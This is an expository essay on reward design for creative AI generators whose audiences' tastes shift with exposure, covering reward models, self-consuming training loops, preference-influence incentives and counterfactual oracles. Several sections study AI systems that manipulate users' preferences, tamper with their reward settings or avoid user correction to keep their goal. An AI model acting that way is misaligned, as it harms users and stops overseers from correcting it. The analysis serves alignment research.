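# Rewarding creative AI against fixed preferences or unexposed judges

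## How a generator and its audience change each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used to train a generative model when people can recognise good work but cannot write down a rule for it. It suits creative work such as fiction, pictures and music. Most readers can say which of two stories they prefer, for example, but no formula separates a good story from a dull one. Developers of a *generator*, a model that produces creative work, collect people's choices, fit a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those choices, and adjust the generator until its work scores well on the reward model.

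The procedure treats taste as fixed, but people's tastes may change after *exposure* to a generator, meaning that they have read, seen or heard enough of its work for it to affect them. When the developers ask those people for new judgements, the answers partly reflect the generator's own influence. An *anchor* is any standard of judgement that developers keep from shifting with this audience.

### From comparisons to scores

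Suppose a reader sees two stories, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, gives each story a score $r$ and ties the choice to the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two stories with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring story a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%. The score gap can be calculated from the probability with $r_A - r_B = \ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. Adding ten points to every story's score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, therefore concludes that developers should check a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons that were not in its training data, and should not read its raw score as an amount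 of quality.

In an invented example, 45% of readers prefer ornate stories to plain ones before a story generator's release, and 70% do after months of exposure. The gap rises by 1.05, from ln(45/55), about −0.20, to ln(70/30), about +0.85. Because its sign changes, a generator trained on the early judgements should lean plain and one trained on the late judgements should lean ornate. The two percentages are not enough to determine how much of the change the generator caused. That part is the *induced preference shift*, and the change that would have happened without the generator is the *natural preference shift*.

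A single gap also doesn't show how readers disagree. A figure of 45% could equally come from a crowd in which everyone is nearly indifferent or one in which a large minority loves ornate prose and the rest can't stand it.

Developers cannot put every possible story to a vote, so they need scores for stories nobody has judged. The usual recipe, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and trains it on pairs in which people chose one text and rejected the other. For each pair, training reduces

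$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve above. The quantity is small when the chosen text outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, did this for short fiction, using stories that users of a Reddit writing forum had posted in answer to shared prompts. They paired the stories and treated the one with clearly more upvotes as the readers' choice. Older stories have had longer to gather votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later. They also balanced the lengths, because the winners had been longer in about 65% of pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs agreed with readers on 78% of comparisons in a separate test set, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose chatbot they tried as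 a judge. In fifty pairs they read by hand, the winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. The training stories all date from before 2023, so the scores reflect what one online crowd liked, largely before machine-written fiction was common.

Training a generator on such scores is a loop. The generator receives a prompt and writes a story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring stories become likelier. Lambert gives the objective as

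$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same generator before training. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the generator from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates readers' judgements, and hard enough training raises the score while real quality falls (*overoptimisation*).

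### Drift and incentive

A generator can shift readers' taste even if nothing in its training favours that result, because readers gradually get used to what they see often. The generator has an incentive to shift taste when its training objective gives more reward for doing so. Optimisation then pushes it towards work that shifts taste.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve on this measure by making better predictions, or by changing who its users are or what they like so that they become easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour present when the behaviour would raise performance, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, for instance because it is trained only on performance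 at the current step.

In the simulated recommender, user interests drifted by design. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners over the worst, the drift started earlier, moved faster and went further, even though the performance measure had not changed. This was a toy model of news readers and involved no creative work, but it shows that changing the training procedure can expose an incentive that the developers never wrote down and had no reason to suspect.

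In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally define an objective as having an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy changes people's preferences compared with doing nothing. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing this incentive does not stop preferences from drifting, and that a system with an incentive to *preserve* preferences would often be worse, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

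Five anchors recur in what follows:

- Developers can score new work by *pre-exposure preferences*, what people preferred before they met the generator's work.
- They can use a *frozen reward model*, one they do not retrain while they train and release the generator.
- They can hand the judging to *unexposed raters*, people who have met none of the generator's work or very little.
- An *expert panel* of writers, editors, critics or other practitioners can supply the reward.
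- Developers can leave the judging to the audience and subtract a penalty for the preference shift they estimate the generator induced.

### Selection by an audience whose taste stays put

Preferences can shape a generator even when nobody builds a reward model. Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later generators can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assuming that taste never changes. In their model, a generator makes K candidates, a user picks one according to a many-item version of the Bradley–Terry rule, and the next generator trains on the picks.

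They proved that the expected reward (strictly, the expected exponential of the reward) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance across the output. The rise stops only when the variance reaches zero, at which point the generator makes only the highest-scoring works that its first version could make.

With very large candidate sets, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one run of reward-model training with the penalty $\beta$ set to 1/t. If the output starts half ornate and half plain, and the invented readers keep their original 45–55 split, each round multiplies the odds of an ornate story by 45/55. After ten rounds about 12% of the output is ornate, and after twenty under 2%, although 45% of readers would still choose it.

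Mixing in real data slows this down. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if each round includes enough real data relative to the number of candidates, the output stays within a fixed distance of the real data and the reward still rises above its starting level.

The result depends on the generator being trained in isolation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, kept taste fixed and let two models train on each other's output. With enough real data, training again reached a stable point. A larger share of human-selected data always helps an isolated model, but here it could leave a model further from its own users' preferences once the other model's output fed back into it.

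### When taste moves as well

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) models an audience whose taste can change. It tracks the generator's output as the share $p(x)$ of each kind of work $x$, and the audience's taste as a vector $w$ of weights on features of the work. A work's reward is how closely its features match $w$, on a scale from −1 to 1.

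The generator updates by

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that the generator made and users selected. The rest comes from fixed reference data, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $H_t(x)$ is above 1 for work that users pick more often than chance and below 1 for work they pick less often. With large choice sets, it equals $e^{\tau r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{\tau r(x)}$ over the generator's output, where $\tau$ sets how strongly $r(x)$ affects users' choices.

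The audience updates by

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

so taste keeps most of its old value and moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards $\bar{\varphi}$, the average features of the new output. Neither rule looks ahead. The generator imitates what users picked and taste follows the output as a by-product, which makes this a model of drift with no incentive in it.

When all the training data is user-selected output ($\eta = 1$), a mixture can last only if every surviving kind of work earns the same reward. Otherwise selection keeps shifting output towards whatever scores higher. Each kind of work has its own end state, in which the generator makes only that kind and taste has aligned with it. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind with a large enough head start takes over permanently. Where the kinds barely overlap in features, their proof requires the winning kind to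 make up nearly nine-tenths of the output already, and taste to be close to that kind already.

When readers' taste changes with what they read, the result can be the opposite of what fixed taste would give. Suppose, in the two equations, that the invented readers start with their gap of −0.20 and the generator starts with 90% ornate stories. (The settings are those of the image experiments below: $\tau$ = 5, $a$ = 0.01, very large choice sets, no reference data.) At first the readers' picks reduce the ornate share, to about 83% of output by the sixth round. But reading mostly ornate prose shifts their taste toward it, and around then a majority comes to prefer it. After that, selection and taste both move toward ornate stories. By round 27 about 70% of readers prefer them, the figure in the example, and practically everything the generator writes is ornate. If taste had stayed at its starting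 value, under 4% of the generator's output would have been ornate by then.

That result is calculated, so it is only as good as the rule for how taste changes. Wei and colleagues support the rule by citing experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' views, but they chose the adaptation rate $a$ rather than measuring it on an audience. In every variant they write down, taste moves towards the output, so readers never tire of a style and turn against it, as real readers surely sometimes do.

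They prove that with reference data and a small enough $\eta$, the coupled system has a single stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point, so early accidents no longer determine where it ends up. At that outcome, taste equals the average features of the output, which consists mostly of reference data, so whoever picks the reference set largely determines what this audience ends up liking. The method anchors what the generator makes, but someone still has to decide what the reference set should contain.

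### The image runs and the theorem

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and frog. A classifier's class probabilities stood in for the features, and the formula chose the images without any human participants. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images, the formula kept 5,000, and the generator trained on a batch of that size.

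With no reference data and a simulated audience that liked aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When the audience liked cats instead, cats came to dominate. When ordinary CIFAR-10 images made up 90% of each batch, the mix of classes stayed nearly even for both audiences. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly on news text, though less smoothly. With no reference data and an audience that liked sport, sports stories passed 90% of its output within ten rounds.

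The mixing proportions explain some of the stability. If nine-tenths of a batch is spread evenly over ten classes, aeroplanes can make up at most 19% of it, even when every selected image is an aeroplane. In a half-and-half mix the limit is 55%, and aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%, close to the most that selection could produce. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, taste still keeps 82% of its starting value after 20 rounds, so one audience still wanted aeroplanes and the other still wanted cats, although both received much the same mixture.

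The theorem that promises a single outcome does not cover these runs. It requires

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $L_p$ and $L_w$ are worst-case bounds on how strongly a change in output or in taste can alter the next round's output. The experiments set $\tau$ = 5. Then $L_p$ is about 9.7 × 10⁸ and $L_w$ about 4.9 × 10⁹, and the permitted $\eta$ is below about 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or roughly one selected item in eleven billion. The stable runs used 0.1, about a billion times as much. In a batch of 5,000 images the theorem has no room for even one synthetic picture.

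Softer choices raise the limit, but only to about 0.3% at $\tau$ = 1 and to one in six as $\tau$ approaches zero, where users pick at random. Wei and colleagues call the constants worst-case and say that larger shares work in practice. That seems right, but the evidence comes from the runs themselves, each with a single simulated audience.

They also worked out which reference data a developer should buy. With users who preferred aeroplanes and a target of at least 8% for each of four rare classes, a uniform reference set that made up half the data missed the target on all four. A set weighted towards the rare classes met the target with only a third of the data coming from outside the loop. A uniform set had to fill 80% of each batch to meet the target, and the weighted set cost about a third less.

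### Freezing the taste vector

Hold $w$ at its starting value and the reward of each work becomes a constant. The generator no longer chases an audience that it is itself moving, and the stability condition loosens to $\eta L_p < 1$, though at $\tau$ = 5 that still allows only about one selected item in a billion. For large choice sets the frozen system has an explicit end state:

$$p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z - \eta\,e^{\tau r(x)}}$$

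with $Z$ a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Each work gets its share of the reference data, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With little selected data the factor is close to 1 everywhere. As the selected share approaches the whole, the top-scoring work takes nearly everything.

A frozen target still concentrates the output, because selection applies the same ranking of works every round. A vector that puts aeroplanes slightly above cats doesn't encode how many cats people would like to keep seeing, and the output that scores highest on it contains no cats.

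The main collapse in the CIFAR-10 runs occurred with nearly fixed taste, because the simulated taste hardly changed at an adaptation rate of 0.01. At a rate of 0.3, the output concentrated more slowly. Taste first followed the still-mixed output, which weakened the preference for aeroplanes, and only later swung back towards aeroplanes. Ferbach and colleagues had produced the same collapse in 2024 with a fixed reward, the classifier's probability that an image shows an aeroplane. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. The class shares still drifted apart, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. By analogy, a frozen reward model for fiction could unintentionally make a genre rarer if stories in that genre scored slightly lower.

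The frozen equation holds readers' taste fixed, but a developer can freeze only the measurement of taste. Readers' actual taste keeps changing as they read. If the developer always scores the half-ornate, half-plain generator's work by the original gap of −0.20, while readers adapt at the rate used in the experiments, less than 1% of the output is ornate after 27 rounds. By then, the share of readers who prefer ornate stories has fallen from 45% to about a quarter.

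## Scoring work by the preferences people had before exposure

A developer who keeps scoring stories by the original gap of −0.20 is judging all later work by readers' preferences on release day, regardless of what those readers think a year later. The argument for doing so is that a generator gains nothing by changing people's taste if the changed taste never affects its score. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that can be used to test this argument, which turns out to be partly right. Their evidence comes from small invented decision problems, with no creative generator and no real audience.

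### Decisions when the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward* version has five parts:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of world states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of mental conditions the person can be in. A condition $\theta$ includes anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and mood, and has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the joint probability of the next state and condition, so an action can change the person's condition as well as the world.

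For a story generator, an action is the next story, the state is what the reader has read so far, and $\theta$ is the reader's taste. One story can have several scores, one for each taste the reader might come to have. Somebody has to decide which of them counts, and over $H$ steps there are three obvious choices:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

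$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Real-time reward scores each story by the tastes readers have when they read it, much as a recommender trained on clicks does. Final reward scores the whole series by the tastes readers end up with. Initial reward, the pre-exposure anchor, scores every story by the tastes readers had before the first one. A developer can approximate initial reward by training only on comparisons collected before release.

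Even judgements collected before release are not entirely free of exposure, because a rater normally votes after finishing the story, in the mood the ending left them in. Carroll and colleagues therefore place the usual procedure for training on human feedback closer to final reward, treating each word as a step. On that view, a sentimental last page can win over a rater who disliked everything before it.

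The definition of influence needs a baseline, and they use an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of conditions the person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An influence incentive requires this of every optimal policy, so one optimal policy that leaves the sequence alone is enough to clear the objective.

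For a generator, doing nothing could mean publishing no stories or continuing to use last year's model, and the two baselines would give different results. Carroll and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in a news feed example. They treated showing ordinary news as inaction and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to ordinary Bob. Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Converted Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at +100.

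Bob starts out ordinary, so under real-time reward the first conspiracy theory scores −100. He has been converted by the time he gets the second, so it scores 100 and brings the total to 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing over the same two steps. After a third step the total is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step.

| Steps | Do nothing (all three objectives) | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward | Always influence, initial reward |
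|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing under final reward, even over a single step, because converted Bob judges his own conversion. It never scores higher under initial reward in this example, because ordinary Bob judges every step and gives each conspiracy theory 110 points less than doing nothing.

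Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for deterministic problems with two conditions, where a person who enters the influenced condition cannot leave it. If the long-run average of real-time reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. This would be true of a fiction platform if readers converted to ornate prose rated their stories higher than they had ever rated plain ones, however much they disliked being converted.

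Bob is safe over one step, but a story generator that earns its reward one story at a time can still have a longer effective horizon, because the horizon also depends on what the developer measures. Suppose the developer picks stories by how long subscribers stay afterwards, and retrains the predictor on the results of each release. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle converges on the same policy as planning for the long term if the predictions are accurate enough. The effective horizon is then months, even though each training example is a single story.

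Another weakness of the real-time total is that it adds up Bob's scores from before and after he changed as if they were on the same scale. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in the ordinary condition gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and in the changed condition gives 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both conditions. Real-time reward still favours influence at every step except the last, because the person gives higher scores after changing. A generator trained on star ratings could gain in the same way from readers who had become easier to please.

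Scores fitted to pairwise choices make this worse because they have no fixed zero. If 200 is subtracted from both of converted Bob's marks, he still makes the same choices, but influence now scores lower than inaction at every horizon. So comparisons collected from readers at different dates cannot show whether a real-time objective favours changing those readers. Initial reward avoids the problem because all its scores come from one taste, so adding a constant to them adds the same amount to every policy of the same length. This is probably the best technical argument for the anchor, and it does not depend on any view about manipulation.

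Bob's case does not show that preventing influence is always right. Carroll and colleagues attach the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her into exercising. She dislikes the nudge when tired and wants it once she has energy. Real-time reward favours nudging her, initial reward favours leaving her on the couch, and the mathematics is identical to Bob's. A reader who would never have picked up a novel in verse, and who would have been glad of it afterwards, is in Diana's position. (A stricter test from the same paper, that every version of the person should prefer the system's presence to its absence, permits only inaction in both cases.)

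### Starting from a taste that has already moved

If scoring starts after Bob's conversion, his initial preferences are those of a conspiracy theorist, so initial reward gives 100 for each conspiracy theory and takes away 100 for each step without one. The best policy keeps him converted. If he returns to his ordinary self by chance, the best policy converts him again, and his objections at that point don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that measuring his preferences again may not help, because a converted Bob asks for more conspiracy theories.

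People who haven't been exposed to one system may have been exposed to another. A developer launching a second story generator might survey readers who have spent a year with the first, find that 70% prefer ornate stories, and use the resulting gap of +0.85 as the anchor. This survey measures taste before exposure to the second generator but after exposure to the first. The second generator would then keep giving ornate prose to readers who were starting to tire of it.

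Lock-in can also reward a system for preventing new experiences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a robot helps a human player. The player cares about the team's score and also enjoys particular jobs. The weight on handling onions, $\theta$, starts at 0, so all the enjoyment comes from carrying plates. Each onion the player delivers moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A single onion would raise $\theta$ to one half, and the player would start choosing onion work, which gives no enjoyment under the original preferences. A robot trained to maximize reward under those original preferences would therefore benefit from physically blocking the player from delivering that first onion.

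The robot has an incentive to preserve the player's taste because that taste determines what the player does next, which affects the score. Whether a story generator has the same incentive depends on what the developer scores. If the score depends only on the text, readers' later taste doesn't affect it. If the developer scores which stories readers request or finish, and judges those choices by readers' old taste, a story that broadened their taste would lower later scores, so the generator would have an incentive not to write it.

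### Serving the old taste can produce a new one

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and values it at −10 per step.

Initial reward uses the ambitious Derek's scores throughout, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This changes the original preferences that the objective was supposed to protect. The recommendation stays the same however large the loss, even if −10 becomes −1,000, because the unhappy poet's scores never enter the total. Real-time reward does better here and leaves Derek alone. Final reward favours keeping him writing until the last step and then letting him stop, so that an ambitious Derek again does the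 judging.

Derek's unhappiness is a by-product of getting what he wanted, but an assistant can also change someone's preferences as a means of satisfying the original ones. Suppose Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant trained on his initial preferences makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and so he drinks two. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 by his original preferences, instead of −1, but scores −5 by his new ones.

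The same could happen with stories. In the short-fiction data that Fein and colleagues collected, the stories readers preferred often had a twist. Suppose a reward model learns this preference before release, and the generator then puts a twist in every story. Say readers value a twist at 1 point more than a straightforward ending in the first ten stories, and 1 point less after that. After fifty stories, the anchored score for the twists is +50, but scoring each twist by the reader's taste at the time gives 10 − 40, or −30. These figures are made up, but people often tire of a repeated trick.

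Carroll and colleagues' news-feed example is similar. A reader rates clickbait above ordinary news at first, then becomes disillusioned with the whole feed. The best policy under initial reward is to serve clickbait at every step. A system that plans more than one step ahead under real-time reward serves ordinary news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later ratings to lower. The audience's current ratings are the better guide in this case, since they reflect the disillusionment. A developer who discards current ratings to keep out manipulated taste also loses honest complaints.

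### Planning with the present reward function

Causal diagrams show more exactly what an anchor removes. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's action to its reward. One way to cut the path through taste is to have the agent ignore future changes in its reward function when it plans.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for agents that can alter the program computing their reward. In their example, an agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds to a goal area. Two settings determine how much each is worth. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. The agent can correct the settings by visiting the user, or flip either one between −1 and +1 by stepping on it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent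 sets both to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimisation*. At step $k$ the agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function in force at that moment. It maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

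where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's setting at step $t$ and $m$ is the last step. Flipping a setting no longer makes the imagined future look better. The standard also moves with time, unlike initial reward, since tomorrow's plan uses tomorrow's reward function.

The agent's next step depends on whether it takes those later changes of goal into account when it plans. If it does, it has a reason to protect its present reward function, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which is lock-in again. If the agent plans as though its present goal will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or avoid the correction. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as the designers wanted.

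According to Everitt and colleagues, this second result assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world, and *state-based*, meaning that a score depends on the state of the world and not on how the reward function has since changed. If the agent takes later changes to the function into account, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Unless all three conditions hold, such an agent may have reasons to alter the function as well as to preserve it.

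Unlike a setting stored in a computer, a reader's taste cannot be private in this sense, because readers act on it when they buy books, write reviews and type prompts. A reward model trained on past comparisons comes closer to meeting the assumption, provided that it scores the text and nobody adds a term for how satisfied readers will be next year. Such a term would make the reward depend on future taste again. Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that learn while they are deployed. They expect much of the analysis to hold when data collection and training are separate phases, as they often are for generators, but leave the details to later work.

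Carroll and colleagues point out that initial reward becomes essentially the same procedure if the system replans at every step using the person's current preferences. When they recalculated their examples this way, the assistant still pushed the ambitious Derek into poetry but stopped once he was unhappy. The disillusioned reader got ordinary news, while Bob, once converted, still got conspiracy theories. Updating the standard therefore helps people who have come to dislike what they are getting, but not those who have come to like it.

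### Rewarding only what nobody has read

Another way to stop an AI from earning reward by influencing people is to reward it only when its output had no chance to affect anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this principle in its design for a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Without this safeguard, it might earn a high score with a self-fulfilling answer or one that manipulates the people reading it.

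Someone asks for a number $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers $o$. Usually it gets a reward of zero, shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the oracle. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a rule such as $-(F-o)^2$ that gives the best expected score to the honest average forecast. The oracle must answer before the erasure is decided either way, so its best answer is always $E(F \mid E)$, the figure it would expect if nobody read the forecast.

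One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a forecast, each company earned a set amount. When the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the set amount was 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. If it had trained on the published outcomes, it would have settled on a forecast of 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

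In the experiment, publishing the oracle's forecast raised profits by 30%, even though the oracle had no incentive to raise them.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the diagram has no path to the reward from how people react to the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model the system plans with. Nobody has to discard real answers, but the result depends on how well that model represents a world without them.

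Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee depends on an automatic judge that the oracle cannot manipulate, which is hard to provide for fiction. A company's profit can be measured without anyone reading the forecast, but a story's appeal shows only when someone reads it. If a panel reads the withheld stories, the generator can earn reward by manipulating the panel. A reward model can score them without human readers, but then the developer has to trust that the generator cannot exploit the model's errors. Only withheld stories receive reward, so a developer who withholds one in a hundred and needs 10,000 scores must generate a million stories.

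They also warn against asking the same question again after an erasure. If a second oracle answers it and people read that answer, the first oracle's best forecast describes a world that the second has already affected. A platform that withheld one story and replaced it with another by the same generator would make the same mistake. Even without a replacement, withholding a story removes only the reward for influencing readers with that story. Any current readers whose taste the developer consults have read everything already published, so the accumulated change in their taste remains. To learn what they would have liked without the generator, which is what natural-shift objectives require, the developer would have to keep all of the generator's stories from some group of readers or estimate the answer.

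People can still change when a system plans with the present reward function or is rewarded only for unread work. Both methods remove a particular reason for the system to change people, but Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive more broadly. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting at random. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but if random actions happen to shift preferences, every optimal policy shifts them, so the objective has an influence incentive by this definition.

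A fixed preference for plain prose can have the same effect. It did with the invented readers, whose taste drifted towards plain stories even though the generator was not rewarded for changing it. Some researchers expect such side effects to be milder than influence a system has an incentive to exert. Carroll and colleagues do not think developers can rely on this, and they cite a simulated recommender system in which the side effects were not milder.

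## Frozen reward models and the errors a generator learns to exploit

In practice, a developer preserves pre-exposure preferences by collecting comparisons before release, fitting a reward model to them, and freezing that model. The developer then trains the generator on the frozen model's scores while limiting how far the generator can move from its starting point.

A frozen reward model can be wrong because it learned the taste of the people who made the comparisons incorrectly, or because their taste has changed since. In the running example, readers at release prefer plain stories to ornate ones by 0.20. If the model gives ornate space operas several extra points because a few of them happened to be popular, it is wrong about those readers from the start. If it still scores ornate stories at −0.20 after readers have moved to +0.85, it is out of date. Judgements kept from before release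 can distinguish the two errors. If they contradict the model's scores, the model learned the original taste incorrectly; if only new judgements do, taste has changed. The first error can occur without any change in taste, so researchers can study it with only a reward model and a generator.

### The limit on movement

With the prompts written out, the objective that Lambert gives becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

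Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a story the generator writes for it, and $r(x,y)$ is the frozen score. The distance between the generator $\pi$ and its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the logarithm of how many times likelier each story has become, averaged over the stories the generator now writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. If every story the generator now writes is ten times likelier than before, the generator has moved 2.3 units, called nats. A further nat of movement is worthwhile only if it adds at least the coefficient $\beta$ to the average score.

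The best solution has a simple form, which Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for their work on image generators:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each story's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, so a story that the original generator could never write stays impossible. If the generator starts with half ornate and half plain stories and the gap is −0.20, a $\beta$ of 1 leads to 45% ornate stories, the same as the share of readers who prefer them. A $\beta$ of 0.1 leads to 12%, the same as the ten rounds of selection described earlier, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 leads to almost none.

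The same factor applies to the reward model's mistakes. If it wrongly adds half a point to stories set in space, a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies their odds by about 1.6, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 150. The penalty depends only on how far the generator moves, so it is the same for a move towards an error as for an equal move towards something readers like.

Some developers limit the generator's distance from the original instead of penalizing it, and look for the highest-scoring generator within $K$ nats. Writing $n$ drafts and keeping the one with the highest score also moves the output away from the original, by at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.2 for 64.

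### How well reward models recover readers' judgements

Fein and colleagues had to clean the votes carefully to reach 78% agreement on LitBench, their set of Reddit stories. They also trained small reward models on larger, rougher sets from the same source. Agreement levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs that ignored posting dates, and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that accounted for dates but not length. The model trained on the larger set usually scored the longer story higher. Raw votes reflect timing and length as well as taste, and a reward model fits whatever predicts the votes.

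Fein and colleagues then tested their best reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and 46 crowd-workers compared the two. They preferred the model's top story 57% of the time and its bottom story 41% of the time. The strongest untrained judge did no better than chance. The reward model's margin is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, and this test is closer to real training than the one that produced the 78% figure, because the stories come from a generator. Readers may have had little preference between two chatbot stories, however. If readers split 55–45 on a pair, even a perfect reward model can predict a single reader's choice only 55% of the time.

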